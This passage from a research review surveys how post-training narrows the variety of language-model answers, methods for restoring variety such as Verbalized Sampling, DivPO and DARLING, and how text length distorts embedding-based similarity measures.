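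Less varied answers can be useful. When Wu and colleagues asked for solutions to programming problems, GPT-4 used a smaller range of algorithms than human programmers did, but models produced correct and efficient code more often. The researchers note that if many companies use similar code, they could all have the same security flaw.

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied requests for personal advice. They took 1,280 situations from Reddit, covering 14 contexts, and had a language model sort each reply into one of five approaches:

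- **Healer:** comforts the person and supports their ability to decide for themselves
- **Stoic:** challenges the person constructively
- **Technician:** gives neutral, practical instructions
- **Enabler:** comforts the person but accepts unsupported claims or makes the decision for them
- **Doomer:** criticises harshly and offers no way forward

Healer replies made up 46.2% of human replies and between 91.3% and 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effective number of approaches, which is 1 if every reply uses the same approach and 5 if all five are equally common, was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. Using a different model as the judge changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

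These categories are broad, so two Healer replies can recommend opposite courses of action. The human replies are also not always good advice, since some were contemptuous even though Reddit users had voted for them. When Kumar and colleagues trained a small model to imitate human replies, its approaches became as varied as people's, but 178 raters with experience of giving advice mostly preferred the original model. The frontier models seem to lack the constructive challenge that some situations call for.

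### Shared ideas and recognisable styles

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier can tell chat models apart by their answers. The classifier was trained on answers that several models gave to the same prompts, and it identified the source with high accuracy across many combinations of models. It did better than chance even from the first few tokens of a chat model's answer. Shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy, so it must rely largely on word choice rather than word order.

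Models' answers can be this easy to tell apart and still contain the same ideas. Suppose two models always compare time to a river, but one ends 90% of its answers with an offer of further help and the other only 10%. A classifier that uses only the ending will be right 90% of the time. If the models differ this much in three independent habits, a majority vote across the three will be right 97% of the time. Repetition within a model makes the task easier because the classifier can rely on the model's habits.

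Qiu and colleagues measured ideas and habits separately in 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all from 2026. They collected 30 answers from each model to each of 279 Infinity-Chat queries and calculated 25 measures of difference. The table shows five of these measures, and higher numbers mean less similar answers.

| What the measure compares | Two answers from one model | Answers from two models |
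|---|---|---|
| Whole-text embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 |
| Use of a stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 |
| Use of a stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 |

Answers from two different models differed in content only a little more than two answers from the same model did. But they differed in their use of a stock opening almost five times as often as same-model answers did. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. Their figures suggest that a single model does too, since two of its answers to the same question share few word sequences.

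They also followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026, using one release a year. Within models, 17 of the 22 significant changes were towards more similar answers. Between models, 14 of the 21 significant changes were towards greater difference. Whether chat models are becoming more like one another depends on the measure, since the embedding distance between them fell by 10.0% while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%.

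These trends may partly reflect differences in size and architecture between releases. The 2026 models were mostly small, because collecting 30 answers per query from the largest commercial models would have been expensive, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

### Base models and other causes of agreement

Preference training could make different companies' models give similar answers, but so could shared web text or training on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination from synthetic text as possible reasons for the similarities they found, but they did not try to separate the causes and left base models to future work. The *NoveltyBench* survey also covers only chat models.

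Wu and colleagues included both the base and chat versions of Llama-2-13B, and they conclude that alignment training is the likely cause of the narrowing. Other comparisons also show less variety after post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, Kumar and colleagues found that the share of Healer replies rose from 26.9% in the base model to 74.0% in the final model, and most of the rise occurred during supervised fine-tuning. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) asked models to play people with different traits and measured how far their behaviour collapsed into the same patterns. Collapse was about 35% in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model and 59% in its instruction-tuned version.

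Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness starts earlier, when a model learns to predict text. They asked three base models to complete metaphors such as "time is a ...", sampling 100 completions per topic. With a plain introduction, the completions about time were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chat assistant might, each model favoured one comparison:

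| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

None of these models had gone through preference training, yet all three gave the same favourite metaphor for doubt, and likewise for language. Models can therefore agree without each having had RLHF. But recent web text contains many answers by ChatGPT and similar assistants, so a base model may have learned from them how an assistant continues after "Sure! Happy to help". Its favourite metaphor could then come indirectly from another model's preference training. Repeating the test on a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT would help show whether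 it does.

An experiment by Fortier and colleagues shows that supervised fine-tuning amplifies an existing favourite more easily than it introduces a new one. When they fine-tuned a model on about a thousand examples plus one comparing time to a sandwich, it still preferred to compare time to a river. But five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to learn it, and ordinary fine-tuning data can easily repeat an idea that often. The experiment therefore doesn't support their claim that fine-tuning cannot introduce a new favourite.

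The most direct evidence that preference training makes different models' answers more similar comes from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two open training pipelines that start from different base models. Qiu and colleagues report that the embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO. Both pipelines come from the Allen Institute for AI, so their preference data may be more alike than the data of rival companies.

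Surveys also record only a model's default answers. Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model that favours one view when the prompt doesn't specify any from a model that can no longer express the others. GPT-4o's five identical car recommendations fit either description. When Zhang and colleagues kept asking for a different answer within the same conversation, GPT-4o and two other models gave about as many distinct answers as the human writers. These models could therefore still produce many of the answers missing from their default output.

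## Attempts to bring variety back

Repeatedly asking for a different answer can test whether post-training removed answers or only made them unlikely, and so can other repairs. If a new sampling rule or a reworded prompt brings an answer back, the model could already produce it, because neither repair changes the model. If retraining is needed, the answer may have been lost, or it may have become too improbable to appear in practice. Retraining can also teach a model answers it never had.

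### Raising the temperature

Temperature controls how evenly a program samples from the model's probabilities. At each token, the program raises every probability to the power $1/t$, where $t$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely.

Raising the sampling temperature changes the probabilities at every token, including those where only one token fits. Suppose a model completes "time is a" with "river" 90% of the time and "weaver" 10%. A temperature of 1.4 changes this to about 83% and 17%. Later in the sentence, the only suitable token has a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens split the remaining 0.1% evenly. The same temperature raises their combined share to 9%. Over a hundred such tokens, the model will almost certainly pick an unsuitable one at least once.

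Slocum and colleagues generated two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative using a version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO. At temperature 1, the stories were fluent but often reused the same doctor's name. At temperature 1.4, they varied more but contained many non-words, and one broke off into fragments of computer code.

Raising the temperature also does little to counter strong amplification. With an 80/20 preference, $\beta = 0.1$ and single-token answers, a temperature of 1.4 raises the less popular answer's probability from about one in a million to about one in 20,000. Restoring the 80/20 split would take a temperature of 10.

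Min-p sampling discards very unlikely tokens, which makes higher temperatures usable. But Jiang and colleagues found that most sets of answers to the same prompt remained very similar even with min-p and a temperature of 2. Wu and colleagues also found that simple changes to sampling or prompts were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code.

*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues that sampling rules cannot reliably prevent a generated text from looping or losing variety, because the model's hidden states have become confined to a small region. The paper is about variety within one text, so it doesn't explain why separate answers to a short prompt are similar.

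### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the request:

1. The system prompt asks for five possible answers, each with a probability. It can also ask for unusual answers only, such as those with a probability below 0.10.
2. The model writes all five answers in one reply, with a number beside each.
3. The program repeats the request until it has enough answers. Thirty poems take six calls.
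4. The user keeps them all, or a program picks one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

These probabilities are part of the text the model writes, so they can differ from the ones it uses to choose tokens.

According to the paper, a chat model gives the most typical reply to each kind of request. The typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one familiar joke, while a request for five jokes with probabilities typically gets a range of jokes, which should resemble the range in the training text. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

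In creative writing, the method and its variants raised average embedding distance to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level for direct requests. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

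Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced almost all of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, so the request for probabilities seems to matter for stories.

Average distance can exaggerate the gain, because a model can avoid repeating itself within a list and still write the same list every time. If all six lists contained the same five unrelated jokes, 83% of the pairs among the 30 answers would still consist of two different jokes.

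The standard method reduced quality somewhat, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but less in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Two variants, one in which the model reasons first and one in which it adds answers over several turns, improved the larger models' quality. On questions with many correct answers, nearly all the answers remained correct.

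An experiment with checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B gives the best evidence about the cause. The base model's diversity score for poems was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30% at both stages. DPO therefore about halved the variety of the default answers but hardly reduced the variety the model could produce when asked for a range of answers. Fine-tuning may have removed some answers entirely, which would explain part of the gap between 30% and 45.4%, though some of the base model's variety was probably bad writing.

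In an independent test, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did worse than a plain request to list all the answers to a simple question. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 8B reached 92.4% and 89.3%. Most of the difference for GPT-4o came from putting the instructions in the system prompt, where a plain request scored 76.3%. Asking for probabilities thus added little on these questions, but the test didn't cover stories, where doing so had helped most.

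Other methods recover missing answers without retraining. *SimpleStrat* opens with the example of a model that picked rock in 99 of 100 games of rock, paper, scissors. It uses stratified sampling, which divides the possible answers into groups and samples from them. This increased coverage by up to five times on questions with many answers. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* describes a decoding method for reaching unconventional ideas, with examples for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

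### Training on rare good answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but change which pairs of answers the model trains on. The model writes a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Their method, DivPO, trains the model to prefer the most unusual answer from a high-scoring group to the most common one from a low-scoring group, whereas ordinary DPO would use the best and worst answers.

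A threshold $\rho$ sets the size of the groups of good and poor answers. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, answers scoring above 7 count as good and those below 3 as poor. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because it contains rare words, or because another language model rates it as different.

The researchers first asked models for random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. They measured diversity as the number of different values divided by the number of valid replies, over 10,000 samples. GPT-4o scored 1.2%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.5% after DPO on answers sampled during training, and 54.1% after DivPO under the same conditions. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the difference in percentage points; the DivPO score is more than six times the DPO score. DPO gave every valid reply the same reward,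 so its low score resembles the collapse that GX-Chen and colleagues saw with random integers.

This task had only one prompt, so it doesn't show whether the variety carries over to other requests. In a second task, the model was given a story title and had to list five words that might appear in the story. It was trained on 5,000 titles and tested on 1,000 new ones. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's answers were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, with a 6.4% lower quality score. When the original Llama model turned these words into full stories, the gain shrank to 15% more unique words, with 2.3% lower quality.

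### Separating variety from the reference model

Soft Preference Learning is Slocum and colleagues' proposal to weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately. With $\lambda$ as the weight on variety, it maximises

$$\text{average reward} + \lambda \times \text{entropy of } \pi + \beta \times \text{average of } \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

When $\lambda = \beta$, this is the ordinary RLHF objective. Otherwise the optimal policy is

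$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the ordinary optimum. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ thus acts as a temperature on whole answers. In the earlier 60/40 example with $\beta = 0.1$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the majority answer's share from 98% to 88%.

A temperature applied to whole answers preserves their order of likelihood, but one applied to each token may not. Suppose a story is equally likely to start with Anna or Ben. Anna's story has two endings, each with a 50% chance. Ben's has one ending with a 70% chance and thirty others with a 1% chance each. Ben's story with the 70% ending is the most likely overall, at 35%. A token temperature of 2 lowers it to 11% and leaves Anna's two stories at 25% each.

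Preserving the order is probably only one reason that Soft Preference Learning keeps text readable. The method trains on pairs of mostly fluent answers, so it may spread probability among those without making garbled text much more likely. Preserving the order would not be enough if each token were independent of the earlier ones, because the two kinds of temperature would then give exactly the same result, including garbled tokens.

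Slocum and colleagues compared the methods on every combination of three quality measures and three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations, and on six of them it also did better than every other sampling method they tried. Its quality still fell when they increased diversity far enough.

Variety helped on hard math problems. With 128 attempts per problem on the hardest part of GSM8K, the method did 10% better than ordinary DPO and 4% better than DPO with a raised temperature. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

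### Rewarding variety and quality together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, include variety in the reward. Their method, DARLING, has the model write eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier decides which of them are essentially the same. Each answer's reward is then

$$\text{quality score} \times \text{share of the other answers that differ from it}$$

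If six of the eight answers tell the same joke and the other two are unique, each repeated joke differs from two of the other seven answers. A repeated joke with a quality score of 10 therefore gets 10 × 2/7, or about 2.9, while a unique one with a score of 5 gets the full 5.

The researchers trained Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. They compared DARLING with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they ran with the quality score alone. The table shows the number of distinct answers on *NoveltyBench* and the win rate on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4o.

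| Model and training | Distinct answers out of 10 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before this training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Reinforcement learning on a reward model also greatly reduced variety in the quality-only run. DARLING prevented this loss in the small model and increased variety in the large one.

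Part of DARLING's advantage comes from a separate change. GRPO normally divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Li and colleagues dropped this step for DARLING. Dropping it from the quality-only method too raised the 8B model's win rate to 52.6%, which reduces DARLING's lead from 6.4 points to 2.6. With the step restored, DARLING gave only 3.35 distinct answers. The classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as the *NoveltyBench* scorer, so some of the measured variety may come from errors the two classifiers share.

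A cruder diversity reward, given for four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, failed in mathematics. The model often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. With DARLING's classifier, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose by 3.5 points on the first attempt, and by 7.6 points when one correct answer in 128 attempts was enough.

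One of the paper's examples shows a possible drawback. A user asks for one place to buy a leather wallet and doesn't want to hear the whole thought process. Before training, the 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. Afterwards it names Fossil once, Bellroy twice and Coach once, but adds a long justification each time.

### Models that are too varied

DivPO and DARLING reward answers for being different and set no limit on variety. In the random-person task, a model trained with DivPO gave about 5,200 different first names in 10,000 replies. Real people share first names much more often than that, so a model's answers can also be too varied.

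Skobelev and colleagues measure both too little and too much variety against a target set of human answers. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. Two people then agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If a model splits 95/5, two of its answers agree with probability 0.905. Dividing that by the human figure gives a ratio of 1.56, which means the model's answers vary too little. A 50/50 split gives a ratio of 0.86, which the researchers call over-dispersion. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model matches the human split, because a model that chose A only 30% of the time would also score 1.

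Their theory explains why supervised fine-tuning on limited data can cause either error. If $p$ is the human distribution and $b$ is the model's average error over many training runs, the expected gap in agreement is

$$\text{variance between runs} + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b$$

The first two terms can only make the model narrower. If half the runs learn an 80/20 split and half learn 60/40, the average split of 70/30 is correct, but the expected agreement is 0.60 instead of 0.58. The last term can be negative. Before training, a model that starts at 50/50 has a squared error of 0.08 and a last term of −0.16, so its agreement is 0.08 too low.

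The researchers also prove that the gap is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. A model that learns the distribution well enough must therefore have roughly the right variety. The bound is useful for single survey answers, but not for long texts, where small errors at each token add up to a large divergence.

They tested four models with at most 4 billion parameters on 473 questions from three social surveys. Each prompt described a person by age, education and similar traits, and they compared the model's answer probabilities with the answers of real people who shared those traits. After about 3,000 training examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the US General Social Survey started at 0.99 and rose to 2.22 early in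 training before it recovered. The probabilities of individual answers also moved much closer to the human ones.

For programming, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions. They could score only valid Python programs.

| Model | Valid programs before training | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.8% | 1.04 | 0.97 |
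| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 43.1% | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 13.5% | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models were more varied than people, while Gemma 3 was less varied. Fine-tuning corrected both problems. The evidence that the Qwen models were too varied is weaker than it looks, because most of their programs were invalid before training and the models ran with different default settings.

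The researchers also trained the survey models on the same questions they used to test them, though separate checks with new respondents gave similar results. The study therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model how a population answers the training questions. It doesn't show that the model's answers to new questions will have the right variety, or that the missing answers were still in the model before this training.

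### When narrow answers are better

If a question has one correct answer, a user who asks it once gains nothing from variety in the answer itself. This fits Slocum and colleagues' result that ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics. Varying the wording or method can still be useful if the conclusion stays the same.

Safety refusals need even more consistency, because an attacker can repeat a request. A model that refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time has an 87% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent attempts. If it refuses 99.99% of the time, the chance is about 1%. Any general method for making rare answers more common could therefore weaken refusals, and developers need to test for this separately. *Verbalized Sampling* reports no loss of safety.

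A simulated person should also be consistent. If a model plays a retired teacher, her age and opinions should not change each time someone asks. In a simulated population, the variety should come from differences between the characters.

The right target for variety depends on the purpose of the request. For "name a US state", *Verbalized Sampling* measured success by closeness to the frequencies in web text, which favour states that people write about often. Someone who wants a random state needs each of the 50 to have a 2% chance. Someone simulating a survey needs answers in the proportions that people would give them, including their mistakes. Story ideas have no natural proportions, so counting the distinct ideas above some level of quality may be more useful.

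No fixed amount of variety suits all of these requests. Two recent methods train models to vary their answers on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with special tokens that each select a different mode of answering, and *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to offer several correct kinds of answer through a controllable sampling method. With either approach, a developer could leave the control off for refusals and factual questions and turn it on for brainstorming.

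## How text length and context affect measured variety

Researchers often judge the variety of answers by comparing text embeddings, but embeddings depend on a text's length as well as its meaning. Two long texts can get a higher similarity score than two short ones even if their ideas are no closer. Length also affects what a model writes, because its next word usually becomes more predictable as its answer grows.

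### Why averaging makes long texts look alike

Many embedding models use mean pooling, which averages a text's token representations into one vector. In most transformers these representations are anisotropic, meaning they share a common direction, so even tokens from unrelated texts tend to have positive cosine similarity.

In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) derive the consequence from a simple model in which each token vector is the sum of a part that all tokens share and a token-specific part that points in a random direction. The shared part has a squared length of 1, and the token-specific part has a squared length of $c$.

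1. Averaging $n$ tokens leaves the shared part unchanged, but the token-specific parts mostly cancel. What remains of them has a squared length of about $c/n$.
2. The average vector therefore has a squared length of about $1 + c/n$.
3. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the remainders from two different texts are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of the two averages comes almost entirely from the shared part, so it is about 1.
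4. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two average vectors gives the expected cosine for texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens:

$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + c/m)(1 + c/n)}}$$

With $c = 10$, the similarity is 0.50 for two texts of 10 tokens each and 0.91 for two texts of 100 tokens each, although the two pairs are equally unrelated. Mitra and Kumar found the same dependence on length in random vectors that did not come from a language model.

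The size of the effect depends on $c$:

| Token-specific part, $c$ | Two texts of 10 tokens | Two texts of 100 tokens | Two texts of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Even short texts all score close to 1 with each other if the shared part is very strong, whereas scores stay close to 0 until the texts are quite long if it is very weak. Mitra and Kumar write that the effect grows with anisotropy, and they attribute its near absence in CLIP, a model for images and captions, to a small $c$. But by their definition, weak anisotropy means a large $c$, so their CLIP result fits the formula only if $c$ is large compared with the length of the captions.

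The same problem affects comparisons of hidden states inside a model. In four code models, Mitra and Kumar found that differences in length explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how close other programming languages appeared to Python. They suggest that Python looks close because its programs are short, but their formula predicts that shorter programs should look less similar to others, so length may not explain Python's apparent closeness. The study of hidden-state drift by He and colleagues avoids the problem by using windows of equal length.

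### Reddit comments and the length-only placebo

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier study by Liu of two political forums on Reddit. That study found that comments by conservatives became more alike after December 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, while comments by liberals changed much less. It used averaged token vectors from DeBERTa, a language model not trained to judge sentence similarity.

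Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. Under DeBERTa, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. This rise is eight times the change that the original study reported for conservatives. Under BGE, an embedding model trained to compare texts, average similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612. Under mpnet, another such model, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

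Cutting a comment also removes some of its content, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length. But comments that open with the same stock phrases would look most alike at 10 words, and the results with DeBERTa and BGE were the opposite.

The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. When measured with DeBERTa, this appeared as a steady fall in similarity that ended in 2022. The original analysis extended the downward trend beyond December 2022, found that measured similarity was higher than the trend predicted, and treated the gap as a sudden increase in sameness.

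Liu and Shu tested how much of the result came from comment length by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month. This placebo data kept the changes in comment length but lost all connection to who wrote what and when. Conservatives' similarity rose by 0.0089 more than liberals' in the real data and by 0.0072 more in the placebo data, which is 81% of the reported effect. A separate simulation, which shortened comments from one fixed pool to the lengths observed in each month, reproduced 78% of the effect.

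The researchers then compared comments only with others of similar length and averaged the results. With this correction, none of the three embedding models showed a clear difference between conservatives and liberals.

An increase in text length can also create a false rise in measured similarity. On Super User and Unix & Linux, two sites where people answer technical questions, DeBERTa similarity jumped after November 2022. Answers had grown by an average of 6 words on Super User and 15 on Unix & Linux, and similarity jumped slightly more in the placebo than in the real data.

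### When a correction reverses a real effect

Researchers commonly remedy a shared direction by centring the embeddings, which means subtracting their average from each one. They often then rescale every vector to length 1. Liu and Shu tested this remedy on a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which people wrote short stories with or without an idea from a language model. The experiment had found that stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were more alike than those by writers who had seen none.

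With ordinary embeddings from DeBERTa, BGE and mpnet, stories written with AI help looked less varied than those written without it. After the embeddings were centred and rescaled, the AI-assisted stories looked more varied under all three models.

Rescaling causes the reversal. Suppose that after centring, two AI-assisted stories have the vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and two unassisted stories have (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The assisted stories are only 0.14 apart, while the unassisted ones are 0.63 apart. But the cosine similarity is 0 for the assisted pair and 0.8 for the unassisted one, because it doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors. In the experiment, the AI-assisted stories also lay closer to the overall average, so rescaling magnified the small differences among them.

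Liu and Shu also measured each story's squared distance from the average of the other stories in its group, without any rescaling. This measure, which centring cannot change, showed the original effect. The assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer. After the researchers controlled for length, a smaller effect remained under DeBERTa, but it was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero (p = 0.06). The experiment's main finding therefore holds, although the usual correction would have led researchers to reject it.

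### Attention or changes of topic

The averaging formula assumes that a text's tokens are unrelated, which is not true of real text. Researchers disagree about why long texts converge in practice.

*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) calls the effect length collapse and attributes it to attention inside the embedding model. Attention averages tokens together, which preserves what they have in common and smooths out their differences, like a low-pass filter. The paper argues that this smoothing gets stronger as texts grow, much as dispersion would predict. Its proposed fix, a temperature adjustment to attention called TempScale, brought only small gains.

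In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that changes of topic within a text matter more than its length. They built longer texts from a corpus by repeating each sentence, joining it to the sentences that followed, or joining it to random sentences. In a test with a BGE model on research abstracts, tenfold repetition reduced the average distance between embeddings only slightly. Joining ten random sentences reduced it about three times as much, and joining consecutive sentences had an effect in between.

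This shows that the number of tokens alone is not what matters, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. Repeating a sentence adds no new token-specific parts that could cancel, so Mitra and Kumar's model also predicts little change. Attention's output changes little too, because splitting a weight among ten copies of a word gives almost the same average as putting it all on one copy.

Adding topics to Mitra and Kumar's model shows how length and changes of topic can combine. Suppose every token also has a part that depends on the topic, with squared length $t$, and each text divides its tokens evenly among $k$ unrelated topics. For two texts of $n$ tokens with no topics in common, the expected cosine is about

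$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n + t/k}$$

With $c = 10$ and $t = 1$, two 100-token texts that each cover one topic have a score of 0.48. Extending both to 1,000 tokens without changing topic raises the score only to 0.50, but if each covers ten topics, the score is 0.90. A long text can thus keep a distinctive embedding if it stays on one topic, but long texts that cover many topics tend to have similar embeddings.

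Gao and colleagues prove a related result about how well an average represents its sentences. If ten sentence vectors are at right angles to each other, the cosine between each one and their average is only 0.32. Gao and colleagues also prove that mixing each sentence with others reduces the average distance between the vectors. For 1,000 sentences with an average cosine of 0.4, the guaranteed reduction is at most 0.0006 if the averaged vectors are not rescaled. Cosine similarity rises far more, from 0.4 to about 0.87 between two averages of ten random sentences, because averaging shortens the vectors and cosine divides by their lengths.

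Gao and colleagues also tested whether the convergence harms search. They used single sentences as queries and checked whether the closest match was the text built from that sentence. When each text repeated a single sentence, it almost always was, but when each text joined two different sentences, it was only about 70% of the time. The 70% figure overstates the damage because joining every sentence to the next one puts each sentence in two texts, and returning the other text counts as a failure.

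Averaging token vectors does less harm in models trained to compare texts. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of texts whose average vectors were close even though their token vectors were spread out differently. They scored this loss of information on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.396 for the language model BERT and 0.018 to 0.193 for three embedding models built from it. One embedding model, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, lost more information than the model it came from. The better models bring the tokens of each text close together, so their average represents them well. Similar token vectors within a text can so be useful, as long as the vectors of different texts stay apart.

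### What length could do to results on chat answers

Text length can distort a comparison only if the two sets of answers differ in length and the embedding model is sensitive to that difference. Both conditions are possible in studies of post-training. Kirk and colleagues suspected that longer RLHF answers had affected their measures.

The distortion could go in either direction. If a chat model's answers are longer than the base model's, averaging may exaggerate the loss of variety. But base models often keep writing after they have answered and move on to unrelated subjects. These long texts would have similar embeddings, which would make the base model look less varied than it is and hide part of the loss.

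The effect of length can be large compared with the differences that researchers report. When Reddit comments were cut to 150 words instead of 10, the average distance between them was 67% lower under DeBERTa and 29% lower under BGE. In Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints, average distance fell by 62% to 66% over all of post-training. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Olmo answers responded to the same prompts and excluded the models' long written reasoning. Still, researchers need to check whether length explains a fall like this before they count it as a loss of ideas.

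Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small for *Artificial Hivemind*. Their random pairs of answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2. These scores would have been much higher if length were raising every score through a direction common to all texts, so this form of the length effect cannot explain the high scores for answers to the same query.

A narrower form of this effect could still contribute. Answers to one query share a subject and the general direction, and a longer answer averages out more of what is specific to it. If two answers share a subject and nothing else, and $c = 10$ for the parts they don't share, their expected similarity is 0.83 at 50 tokens and 0.95 at 200. The random pairs cannot reveal this, and Jiang and colleagues describe them only as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

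Differences in length might also help explain a contradiction in Qiu and colleagues' results for models released between 2024 and 2026. Answers from different models became more similar when compared by whole-text embedding but less similar when compared sentence by sentence. If newer models write longer answers, averaging over more text could make whole answers look more alike even as their sentences became more different.

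Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies of sameness that use embeddings and rated how exposed each was to length effects. They put ten at medium risk or higher. None of these ten used a commercial embedding model, or one trained for similarity, to compare groups at a single point in time. The ratings are judgements about study design and don't show that any particular result is wrong. The lower-risk category offers limited protection when post-training changes answer length, since BGE belongs to it and responded strongly to truncation.

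Other evidence of sameness doesn't depend on embeddings. Any reader can see that GPT-4o's car recommendations are identical, and Kumar and colleagues found the rise in comforting advice in Olmo 3 by having a language model sort the replies. These results make it unlikely that length explains all of the narrowing, but they don't show how much of a given embedding score comes from ideas.

The simplest check for chat studies is to compare only answers of similar length to the same prompt. Cutting every answer to its first 50 words would also equalise length, but it would give too much weight to stock openings such as "Sure! Here are some ideas".

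### Fewer choices as an answer grows

Measuring the model's probabilities directly avoids embeddings. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i \right)$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token at step $i$, calculated with natural logarithms and averaged over many samples. If the model always chooses evenly between two tokens, the branching factor is 2. If it always faces a 90/10 split, the branching factor is 1.38.

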